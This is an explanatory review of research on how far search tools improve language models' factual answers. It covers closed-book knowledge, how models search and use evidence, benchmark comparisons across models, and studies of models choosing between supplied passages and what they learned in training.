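# Search Tools and Factual Accuracy in Language Models: Is Access Enough, or Must the Model Be Made to Trust the Evidence?

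## Where does a model's answer come from when it can search?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on a very large body of text. The model can answer a factual question from those weights or from text that a search engine or database has just supplied. Most large developers now ship their models with a search tool, so both sources are usually available, and they sometimes conflict. Some researchers hold that a model with good enough search will answer better with no further help, while others hold that prompts or training must also make it rely on what it retrieves over what it learned in training.

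### What a model can answer without looking anything up

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, also called parameters. Researchers measure it by asking questions closed-book, meaning without any search tools. A model's prior answer is the one it gives, or would give, before it sees any evidence.

The knowledge a model stores during training stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this knowledge as possibly incomplete, incorrect or out of date. It also never included a client's private files or yesterday's news. Further training can add facts, but it costs money and tends to damage the model's existing abilities. The cutoff date is also blurry. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training.

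The answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" changed on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer, according to *UK*, a Deutsche Welle news report (Schumacher, 2026). A model whose training text ends in early 2026 will have Starmer as its prior answer, and will give it as fluently as when it was true. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a ten-week test in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day, the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

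The weights of leading models seem to hold most facts of the kind Wikipedia records, but the models often fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. One test was whether a model could reproduce a fact when primed with the original passage. The other was whether it could answer plain questions about the fact, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed the plain questions on 26–34% of them. Recall was worse for rare facts, with Gemini 3 Pro recalling 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited ones.

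So when a model answers a closed-book question wrongly, the fact is often in its weights but the question didn't elicit it. In that case, a search result might work mainly as a reminder. But Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of questions such as who the prime minister is.

There is also a hard ceiling on storage. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved it with a counting argument. A model with P weights of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. Now take N people and a list of attributes (birthplace, occupation and so on), where attribute a has V_a possible values. Every possible way of filling in that table needs a model state of its own, and taking logarithms gives

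P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ V_a, summed over the attributes.

When a model stores facts in its weights, the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on synthetic biographies needed about eight more weights for each additional fact. They also constructed a model that looks facts up in a database, and its size does not depend on the number of people in the biographies.

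### How a model uses a search tool

A language model can only write text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Developers put a description of the search tool in the model's input, along with a format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, such as "FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne" from the experiments just described, a separate program recognises it, runs the query and pastes the results, called the retrieved evidence, into the input. The model then continues writing.

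A model uses the same weights to produce its answer before and after a search. The search results give it more text to work from, but nothing forces the answer to agree with them.

The older arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a term from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. A program searches a collection of documents with the user's question, adds the best passages to the input, and only then does the model start to answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of an answer a to a question q, given a collection D, as

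P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q, D), summed over the documents d.

The factor on the right is the chance that the retriever picks document d, and the factor on the left is the chance that the model gives answer a when it has d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever finds a passage naming Burnham 90% of the time, and that the model answers "Burnham" 80% of the time with that passage and never without it. The model will then be right 72% of the time. A perfect retriever would raise that only to 80%, because the remaining errors come from how the model handles the passage.

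In a search agent, the model controls the search process. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes reasoning about what is still missing, issues a query, receives passages, and repeats until it judges that it has enough to answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by who makes these decisions. A pipeline can run many rounds of search without being an agent if its designer scheduled the rounds in advance. Unlike a single fixed retrieval, an agent can recover from a bad first query. It can also decide not to search.

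### Five steps from question to answer

When its prior answer is wrong, a search agent must complete five steps to correct it. Most of the examples of failure below come from *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), which tested eight models with search on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026.

1. The model must decide to search. "Who is the prime minister?" practically invites a check. "Which heads of government should we invite to our summit?" depends on the same fact and gives no such hint. Phukan and colleagues built their test on this contrast, and on requests of the second sort that concerned people who had recently died, Claude Opus 4.7 at low reasoning effort ran no search in 68% of cases.

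2. It must write a useful query. "UK prime minister December 2026" will do. "Keir Starmer housing policy" will bring back pages about Starmer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checking on the hot-rod builder Ed Iskenderian, put "alive 2025" in its query although its instructions gave the current date. Iskenderian had died in February 2026. The search returned birthday celebrations, and the model recommended him as a guest curator.

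3. It must open the right source. Old pages about Starmer will stay online for years, many of them without a date. Claude Opus 4.7 asked which Indian chief ministers had once run the railways and got an undated West Bengal government page that still presented Mamata Banerjee as chief minister. In a search trace from *StepSearch* (2025), a query about the prime minister of Iraq also brought up an article on the prime minister of Israel.

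4. It must accept what the source says over a wrong prior answer. Qwen3.7-Max had a Wikipedia passage in its input giving Viktor Orbán's second term as "from 2010 to 2026". It listed him as the sitting prime minister of Hungary anyway. (Asked directly whether Orbán still held the post, the same model got it right.)

5. It must stop and answer. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, at low effort, kept calling the tool and never produced a final answer.

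Whether a model accepts new information can depend on how plausible it looks. In an example trace from *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), the model first recalls Rishi Sunak as prime minister. It then accepts a supplied statement that Starmer holds the post, reasoning that he led the opposition and so could well have taken over. Burnham's appointment is a harder case because he re-entered Parliament only in June 2026. For a model trained on text from before then, the article about his appointment contradicts its memory both of who is prime minister and of Burnham as someone who could not yet have taken the job.

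The chance of passing all five steps is the product of the chances of passing each one, given that the model passed the earlier ones. If each chance is 95%, the product is about 77%. A failure at any step can produce the same final answer, "Keir Starmer", which is why Tang and colleagues warn that scoring only final answers fails to distinguish evidence the model ignored from evidence it never found.

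### Counting what search adds and what it spoils

If the prior answer was right to begin with, the model needs none of these steps, and searching puts a correct answer at risk. Adding search to a model therefore has four possible outcomes for each question. Here they are for 1,000 questions, with invented numbers:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 550 (right stays right) | 50 (right becomes wrong) |
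| **Wrong closed-book** | 250 (wrong becomes right) | 150 (wrong stays wrong) |

Closed-book accuracy is (550 + 50) / 1,000, or 60%. Accuracy with search is (550 + 250) / 1,000, or 80%. The 550 answers that were right both times cancel when one subtracts, which leaves

net gain = (wrong becomes right − right becomes wrong) / all questions = (250 − 50) / 1,000 = 20 percentage points.

A tool that rescued 210 answers and spoiled 10 would have the same net gain. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to make a model more deferential to its sources, but an accuracy score doesn't show it. Models also vary from run to run, so some answers would flip even without a tool, and a fair count needs repeated closed-book runs to measure how many. A model may also decline to answer (abstention), which researchers have to either count as wrong or track separately.

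The choice of questions matters as much as the tool. Phukan and colleagues kept a request only if the model, with search off, recommended the dead or departed person three times out of three. The score without search is therefore zero by design, so every correct answer with search counts as a corrected error, and the test cannot detect cases where search makes a correct answer wrong. This design suits their purpose, but the scores don't measure how much search helps on ordinary questions.

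Six other test sets come up often in this research:

- HotpotQA (2018) has questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with the supporting sentences marked.
- FEVER (2018) has short claims to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it.
- Natural Questions (2019) has real queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia.
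- SimpleQA (2024) has short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer, which OpenAI selected to be hard for the models of the time.
- BrowseComp (2025) has questions with short answers whose evidence is deliberately hard to find on the open web.
- BrowseComp-Plus does the same over a fixed collection of documents that people have checked, so that researchers can separate the quality of retrieval from what the model does with the results.

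Answer keys also go out of date. The StepSearch trace ends with the question of who is "the current prime minister of Iraq", and the answer key gives Haider al-Abadi, who left office in 2018. A model that searched the live web and found the current prime minister would be marked wrong.

### Two positions, and two things people mean by structure

One position is that access is enough. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a study whose researchers say models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason over it. Web search had fallen short in their fact-checking tests. When they instead supplied summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the best setup reached a macro F1 score (an average over the possible verdicts, with 1 as perfect) of 0.90, compared with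 0.27 without the summaries. The effect is large, but giving a model a summary of a finished fact-check comes close to giving it the answer. The lookup proof of Houliston and colleagues, which assumes a database that returns the correct value for any well-formed query, also supports this position. On this view, work should go into the first three steps, and acceptance will mostly follow.

The other position is that the model must be made to put evidence first. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignore text that conflicts with their weights. In her group's experiments, supplied text shifted answers about facts that never change more easily than answers about facts that change regularly, such as who holds an office. Users would want nearly the opposite. Researchers usually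 measure this resistance with the memorization ratio, the share of answers that follow memory among those that follow either memory or the text. Augenstein also cautions that artificial test sets exaggerate the resistance, and that none of the many techniques her group compared for getting models to use their context was clearly best.

The two positions make different predictions about what happens when the input already contains a passage with the information needed to answer correctly. If access is enough, it should matter little whether the model would have answered wrongly without the passage. If the model must also be made to trust the evidence, many wrong answers should stay wrong despite the passage. Prompting or training the model to favour evidence should then correct them, though it may also make some right answers wrong.

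Proposed fixes are often called "structured reasoning", a term that covers two ideas. The first is the order of work, meaning when to think, search and answer. ReAct, a prompting format that alternates written reasoning, tool calls and tool results, sets such an order. So does the instruction Phukan and colleagues gave every model in their common test setup, to call the search tool before answering whenever a fact might have changed since training. The second idea is a rule for which source the model should follow when sources disagree. The training examples in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) include such a rule, which says that the supplied news "supersedes all your prior data" about Google. In its reasoning, the model then recalls Sundar Pichai as chief executive but follows the news instead.

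A model can obey either rule and break the other. Qwen3.7-Max searched before it answered the question about border barriers, and it still named Orbán. A rule that ranks news above memory would have addressed that failure, but it would not have helped Claude Opus 4.7 on the requests where it never searched.

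## How much does a search tool improve answers when nothing else is changed?

The simplest way to test whether access is enough is to ask the same model the same questions with and without search. Researchers who have done this report results ranging from a gain of 59 percentage points to a loss. Most of the variation depends on whether developers trained the model to use its search tool, whether the answer is on the web, and how often the model was right without search.

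### Prompted search in 2023

In 2023 the popular way to give a model a search tool was few-shot prompting, which requires no further training. Researchers put a few worked examples in the model's input to show when to write a query and how to continue from the result. Papers that proposed such methods consistently reported gains. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, then ran 342 experiments under shared conditions and found almost no gains.

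The researchers tested GPT-3 and three Google models (Flan-UL2 and two sizes of Flan-PaLM) on four test sets. The tool was a calculator for the two that require arithmetic and Google Search for the two that require knowledge. Of the knowledge sets, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts, and MuSiQue has questions that chain facts together, such as which county contains a certain radio station's city of licence. The researchers wrote 184 new demonstrations because the well-known ones were probably in the models' training data, and ran each combination with three, five and seven demonstrations.

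Three of the five tool strategies search while the model is writing. SelfAsk splits the question into simpler ones and looks each one up, Inline has the model write a search call in brackets mid-answer, and Interleaving turns every reasoning step into a query. The other two, Check & Fix and RARR, have the model write an answer first. They then search for evidence about what it wrote and revise whatever the evidence contradicts.

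In five of the eight pairings of a model with a knowledge test, the best average score came from a prompt with no tool. In the other three, all on MuSiQue, the best tool strategy added two to five points on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Tools also did not help more with rarely visited topics, where one would expect a model's memory to fail first.

The tool-free prompts did so well on StrategyQA partly because a yes-or-no answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Asked whether a woman was prime minister directly before or after Stanley Baldwin, GPT-3 without search wrote that Baldwin served from 1923 to 1929 and that the woman directly before him was Margaret Thatcher, from 1979 to 1990. It still concluded "no", which is correct. A search engine could correct the history in that answer without changing the score.

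Jacovi and colleagues also explain why earlier papers had found gains. They list five pitfalls:

1. Researchers change the tool along with the strategy, so nobody can tell which one made the difference.
2. They make the tool-free model answer in a format designed for the tool.
3. They test a single model, although the best strategy varies from model to model.
4. They use one prompt with one set of demonstrations, and scores are sensitive to both.
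5. They leave out cost. Tools multiplied the text a model had to read by five to ten, and the text it wrote by two to five.

Comparing a search tool only with the same prompt run without the tool can make a loss look like a gain. On MuSiQue, the smaller Flan-PaLM averaged 13.8 using SelfAsk with Google, but 23.8 with no tool and an ordinary request to reason step by step. Search appears to double the score only when the baseline is SelfAsk with the tool off, where the model had to make up the search results itself and averaged 6.7.

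On the knowledge tests, correcting an answer after writing it clearly beat searching while writing it. The larger Flan-PaLM averaged 34.7 on MuSiQue with RARR and 21.8 with Interleaving. It scored 33.4 with step-by-step reasoning and no tool, so RARR beat Interleaving mostly by avoiding harm. RARR revises a draft only where the evidence contradicts it, which leaves a good draft alone, while a search result inserted mid-answer affects everything after it. With Inline, the score depended heavily on how many search snippets the model received. The same model averaged 22.0 with only the top Google snippet and 33.0 with the top five, compared with 30.8 on the same prompt with search off.

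The models used their tools in at least 70% of cases under every strategy. Jacovi and colleagues read 50 wrong answers and found that, on the knowledge tests, about 60% began with a bad query and 10% with a bad search result. In the remaining 30%, the model used the tool correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Those errors could come from distrust of the evidence or from poor reasoning.

Google's summary *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) called training models to use tools more promising than few-shot tool use, and noted that developers were already doing this with Gemini and GPT-4.

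### The same questions with a built-in search tool

By late 2025, even small commercial models came with a search tool and could decide when to use it. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt did not mention the tool, and each model could search at most twice per question.

The first set had 783 questions about facts settled before May 2024, such as the last year before October 2008 in which the Dodgers played the Yankees in the World Series (1981). Kale checked by hand that the top one or two Google results contained each answer. With search available, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both gains are far larger than any in the 2023 experiments.

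GPT-5-mini searched on 681 of the questions, and for those Kale gives all four outcomes:

| GPT-5-mini, searched questions | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 210 | 33 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 295 | 143 |

The net gain is (295 − 33) / 681, or 38.5 percentage points. Search corrected 67% of the wrong answers and made 14% of the right ones wrong. The results were similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, which searched on 607 questions. Search corrected 246 of its answers (68% of the wrong ones) and made 26 wrong (11% of the right ones), for a net gain of 36.2 points. Kale ran each condition once, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

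GPT-5-mini's table does not match its headline scores, though. A closed-book score of 52.3% means about 410 right answers, but the table contains 243. The other 167 would have to come from the questions on which the model did not search, and there were only 102 of those. One set of figures must be wrong, but the gain from search is large in both.

Claude's figures are consistent with each other, but they show that something besides search changed. On the 176 questions where Claude ran no search, it must have gone from about 80 right answers in the closed-book run to about 121 in the run with search available. The likely cause is a difference in the prompts. Kale's closed-book prompt described the model as an expert at answering "based on provided context", although there was no context, and asked for a structured data format. The prompt for the search run included neither instruction. So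 roughly 5 points of Claude's 33-point gain probably have nothing to do with search.

The second set had 288 questions whose answers had changed after both models' training data ended, such as who is finance minister of South Sudan. Kale gives no closed-book scores for this set, since a model without search should get every question wrong. With search, GPT-5-mini reached 68.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 60.8%. Neither model got anything right when it didn't search, so the errors can be divided by whether the model searched. GPT-5-mini made about 91 errors, 36 without a search and 55 after one. Claude made about 113, 26 without a search and 87 after one.

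Most of the failures therefore came after the model had searched, on questions that a simple Google query would have answered. Kale blames weak queries, but he did not examine what the searches returned, so the 55 and the 87 may also include cases where a search returned the right page and the model ignored it.

Kale also asked for a confidence score with each answer on the older facts. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, got worse with search. The usual measure of calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0. The error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude. Kale reads this as overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's score.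 A model that is right 84.6% of the time would have an error of only 0.154 even if it claimed total certainty every time. Either GPT-5-mini also gave low confidence to many answers that were right, or these figures have a problem too.

The model's confidence scores from answering without search were more useful. In a simulation, Kale allowed a search only when the score fell below a threshold. Accuracy peaked well before the threshold was high enough for the model to search for every question, because searching turned right answers wrong slightly more often when the model had been confident.

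### A tool that the model leaves unused

Commercial models differ enormously in how often they call their search tools. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training data of the five products they tested had ended, as far as they knew. Each question had a "not enough information" option, which counts as wrong in these scores:

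| Product | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 3 |

The scores without search are well above zero because a model can often guess the answer. For example, a model asked which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November could reasonably guess gold.

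Mistral Small's gain was only 3 points because it rarely searched, not because its search tool was poor. It searched on 39 of the 191 questions with a usable result and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it picked "not enough information" without searching. It almost always accepted what it found, but these questions barely test whether a model will give up a belief, because a model has no prior answer about something like a gold price from after its training.

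The comparison between vendors is rough. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to instruct every model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know, but they later audited their code and found that GPT-5 mini had never received the instruction. Grok 4 Fast received it but still searched on about 90% of the questions. For Claude, Gemini and Mistral, a second call converted the search-based answer into a multiple-choice answer, which may have lost some correct answers. This could partly explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's low score, since it ended up with "not enough information" on 70% of the questions.

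*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) makes a smaller but cleaner comparison between two open models of similar size, using the same DuckDuckGo search tool and a set of French trivia questions. With search, Llama-3.1-8B went from 51% to 63%, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 47% to 79%. The researchers suggest that Qwen writes better queries because it is newer and its developers trained it for tool use. A comparison of two models can't separate those causes, but the result fits the change since 2023, when bad queries were the main source of error in models that had seen only a few examples.

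### Finding the answer, or finding the answer key

Search ought to help most when a question only requires looking something up. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested three small commercial models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. On questions about entries in the code's Dangerous Goods List, which is available online, web search added 25 points on average, but the gains varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 5.6 points at 538 times the cost of answering from memory, while GPT-5.4 Mini gained the most at 45 times the cost.

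Search produces a much larger gain on a task that doesn't look like a lookup. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, labels many statements in its reports with a confidence level of low, medium, high or very high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to supply them. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 45.0% to 88.3%.

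Letting a model reason for longer did not bring a comparable improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small amount, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that a lack of access to the right evidence limits models more than their reasoning does.

However, the evidence the model found was probably the original sentence with its label. The IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of the sentence, in reports that anyone can read online. Lacombe and colleagues had also put their dataset, labels included, on the public website Hugging Face. They describe no step to block either source, so a model could find the label by pasting the statement into a search engine.

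The most likely explanation is that Gemini found the printed labels. A small classifier trained on 7,794 labelled statements from the same reports reached only 53.7%, so it would be surprising if reading around the subject took Gemini to 89.3%. The jump is therefore weak evidence that search improves a model's ability to judge how certain a scientific claim is. It is better evidence that a model will accept what it finds. If Gemini did find the labels, it replaced its own guess with the printed one in a great many cases, apparently without needing a special instruction to trust its sources.

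### Questions with no answer to find

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate unpublished statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness, and to give a range with each estimate. They calculated the answers from raw survey data. In a preliminary test of search, they compared four models on 25 questions from each of four datasets, with up to five searches per question.

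Search made the estimates worse overall. Estimates made with search were closer in only 39.8% of comparisons, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009). Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while Gemini 3 Flash's didn't change significantly. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but on only 32 usable questions, too few to rule out luck. The harm was greatest on US health data, where estimates with search were closer in 25% of comparisons, and slight on job-market data, where they were closer in 44%.

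Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already have good internal knowledge and helps those that don't. Their figures support this only in part. In the main experiment, which had no search and four times as many questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same reasoning setting had a larger median percentage error than GPT-5.2 (79.6% against 70.6%), so it had little accurate knowledge for search to disrupt. A simpler explanation is that a search for an unpublished number returns published numbers about something similar, such as a different age group or a different cutoff for "extremely high", and the model gets the answer wrong because it trusts them. This explanation is a guess, since the samples are small and nobody traced the individual errors.

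Some questions have no correct answer, and the right response is to decline or to ask what the user means. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,188 questions, half of this kind. Some ask about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The other half are similar questions that have answers, such as "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" They tested nine models with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia.

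On the answerable half, average accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the share of questions on which models properly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting scores. Over the whole test, the net gain was about 3 percentage points. Most researchers test only answerable questions, so they would see the 13-point gain but miss the drop in abstention.

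More than half of the fall in average abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. It is more worrying that abstention rates are so low both with and without a tool.

Xie and colleagues trace the problem to what searches return. They used another model to classify the retrieved documents. When every document retrieved for an unanswerable question seemed to support an answer, the models abstained 16–20% of the time. When every document indicated that no answer exists, they abstained 89–99% of the time. The models followed their evidence in both cases. But only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer, since people seldom write pages explaining that something is unknown.

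As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven, but its abstention rate kept falling. Telling models that declining is a valid response partly reversed the fall in abstention. Across six models with search, this instruction raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.5 points.

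### How much room a stronger model leaves

The last source of disagreement between studies is the closed-book score itself. Let c be the share of questions a model gets right without search, r the share of its wrong answers that search corrects, and s the share of its right answers that search spoils. Then

net gain = (1 − c) × r − c × s.

As c rises, search has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, and the gain reaches zero when c = r / (r + s). With the rates from Kale's two tables, this threshold is a closed-book accuracy of 83% for GPT-5-mini and 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Above it, searching on every question would make the model less accurate. In practice r and s would change as well, because a model that knows a subject thoroughly should be harder to mislead about it. Still, the formula explains how the same search tool can help a lot in one study and not at all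 in another. It also explains why searching selectively helps. On 200 textbook questions that Pathirage and Srijomkwan included for contrast, every product scored at least 98.5% without search, and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on about 1% of them.

Closed-book scores have been rising quickly. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that tests what models know without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% and its successor Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google's FACTS benchmark tests models on closed-book questions and, separately, on questions with a search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% on the closed-book part and 83.8% on the search part. The two parts have different questions, so the 7.4-point difference doesn't measure the gain from search. Comparing model generations is more informative. Google DeepMind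 reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book part and 55% fewer on the search part. Better memory alone probably wouldn't account for the larger drop on the search part, so the newer model seems to be better at using search too.

Some headline scores for late-2026 models are reported only with tools. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 91.5% on BrowseComp and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but it gives no tool-free score for either benchmark. A table on the third-party site jc-aiwiki lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them. That 5.5-point gain is small compared with the 32- and 33-point gains in Kale, but many of the exam's questions need difficult reasoning that no web page will supply, and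 the table doesn't specify which tools the model had.

The closed-book score also depends on how often a model guesses. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score is about the same. A study that counts abstentions as wrong would give Mythos 5.1 a higher baseline, and so a smaller gain from the same search tool, even if it has no more factual knowledge than Mythos 5.

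## When the evidence is in front of the model, does it still answer from memory?

When a model searches and still answers wrongly, as Kale's two models often did, its score doesn't show whether the search missed the right page or the model ignored it. Researchers can separate these causes by removing the search. They choose or write a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, put it directly into the model's input, and see which answer the model gives. They call this contradiction a knowledge conflict.

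### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a method called entity substitution:

1. Take a question and a passage that answers it. For "Who did the US fight in World War I?", the passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917.
2. Keep the question only if the model answers it correctly from that passage.
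3. Replace every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, here Taiwan.
4. Ask again with the altered passage. In this example, the model still answered "Germany".

Let p_o be the share of altered passages on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substituted one. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If a model is tested on 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substituted one 50 times and something else 30 times, its memorization ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. The ratio excludes the other 30 answers, so a model can have a low ratio and still often fail to give the answer in the passage.

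Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. The researchers tested T5, a Google model, after training it further on Natural Questions. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The answers it gave from memory were mostly ones it had seen in this further training.

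The 1.5% may also reflect facts the model never learned and so couldn't answer from memory. Step 2 checks that the model can answer from the original passage, not that it can answer closed-book. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a simpler conflict test on 31 models and found that the smaller ones almost never gave the author they were supposed to have memorized for a book, but couldn't name the author without a conflict either.

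Larger models relied more on memory in both studies. As T5 grew from 60 million weights to 11 billion, its memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on the questions with familiar answers. The training passages mattered too. Longpre and colleagues trained the model on retrieved passages, many of which didn't contain the answer. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the model later ignored the passages it was given. A model gets better training scores by ignoring passages that don't help, so bad retrieval during training caused part of the reliance on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) fits this explanation. It reports a low memorization ratio for a model that read many passages from a retriever that usually found the answer.

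Some of the resistance was also useful for checking facts. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar material.

### Why fluent passages persuade more

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that crudely swapping one name for another in a passage leaves signs of the change. In one example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital, so the sentence places the Washington Monument in London. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the references to the monument and the country both still suggest.

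The researchers therefore made passages without such leftovers. They asked each of eight models a question closed-book and had it write out the background to its answer. Then they picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage for it from scratch. They discarded cases where a separate program judged that a passage didn't support its answer, and cases where the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since the original answer was evidently not firm. The remaining passages can be both absurd and convincing. One credits a Vivaldi opera to Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games, and describes its 2019 premiere at La Scala.

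When given two passages supporting a rival answer and none supporting their own, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had a ratio of 8.9% on questions about people, places and works. No model exceeded 15.8%. The same models had resisted crude swaps, and the larger ones had resisted most, perhaps because larger models are better at detecting sentences that make no sense.

These low memorization ratios count two different outcomes the same way. When GPT-4's closed-book answer was wrong, as it was on 48.7% of the questions in the starting set, the researchers wrote the rival passage to support the correct answer, so accepting the passage corrected an error. When GPT-4's answer was right, accepting the passage replaced it with a wrong one.

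Models were much less likely to abandon their own answer when the input also contained a passage supporting it. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%. With two passages for its own answer and one against, it was 91.0%, and with one for and two against, it was still 50.3%. Those last two figures would add up to 100% for a model with no preference for its own answer, but they add up to 141% for GPT-4 and 116% for ChatGPT.

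Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term may be too harsh, because a reader who has good reason to believe an answer should give more weight to a passage that agrees with it. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% on the most popular topics, where its memory is probably most reliable. The preference does harm when the memory is out of date. If a search returns old pages about Starmer and new ones about Burnham, a model that remembers Starmer will lean towards the old ones.

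The form and order of the evidence also affected the models' answers. ChatGPT chose the rival answer 56.7% of the time when both sides had a full passage, but 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the rival passage down to a bare answer. Cutting down the agreeing passage made almost no difference. Changing only the order of the passages shifted the ratios of PaLM2 and Llama2-7B by more than 30 points.

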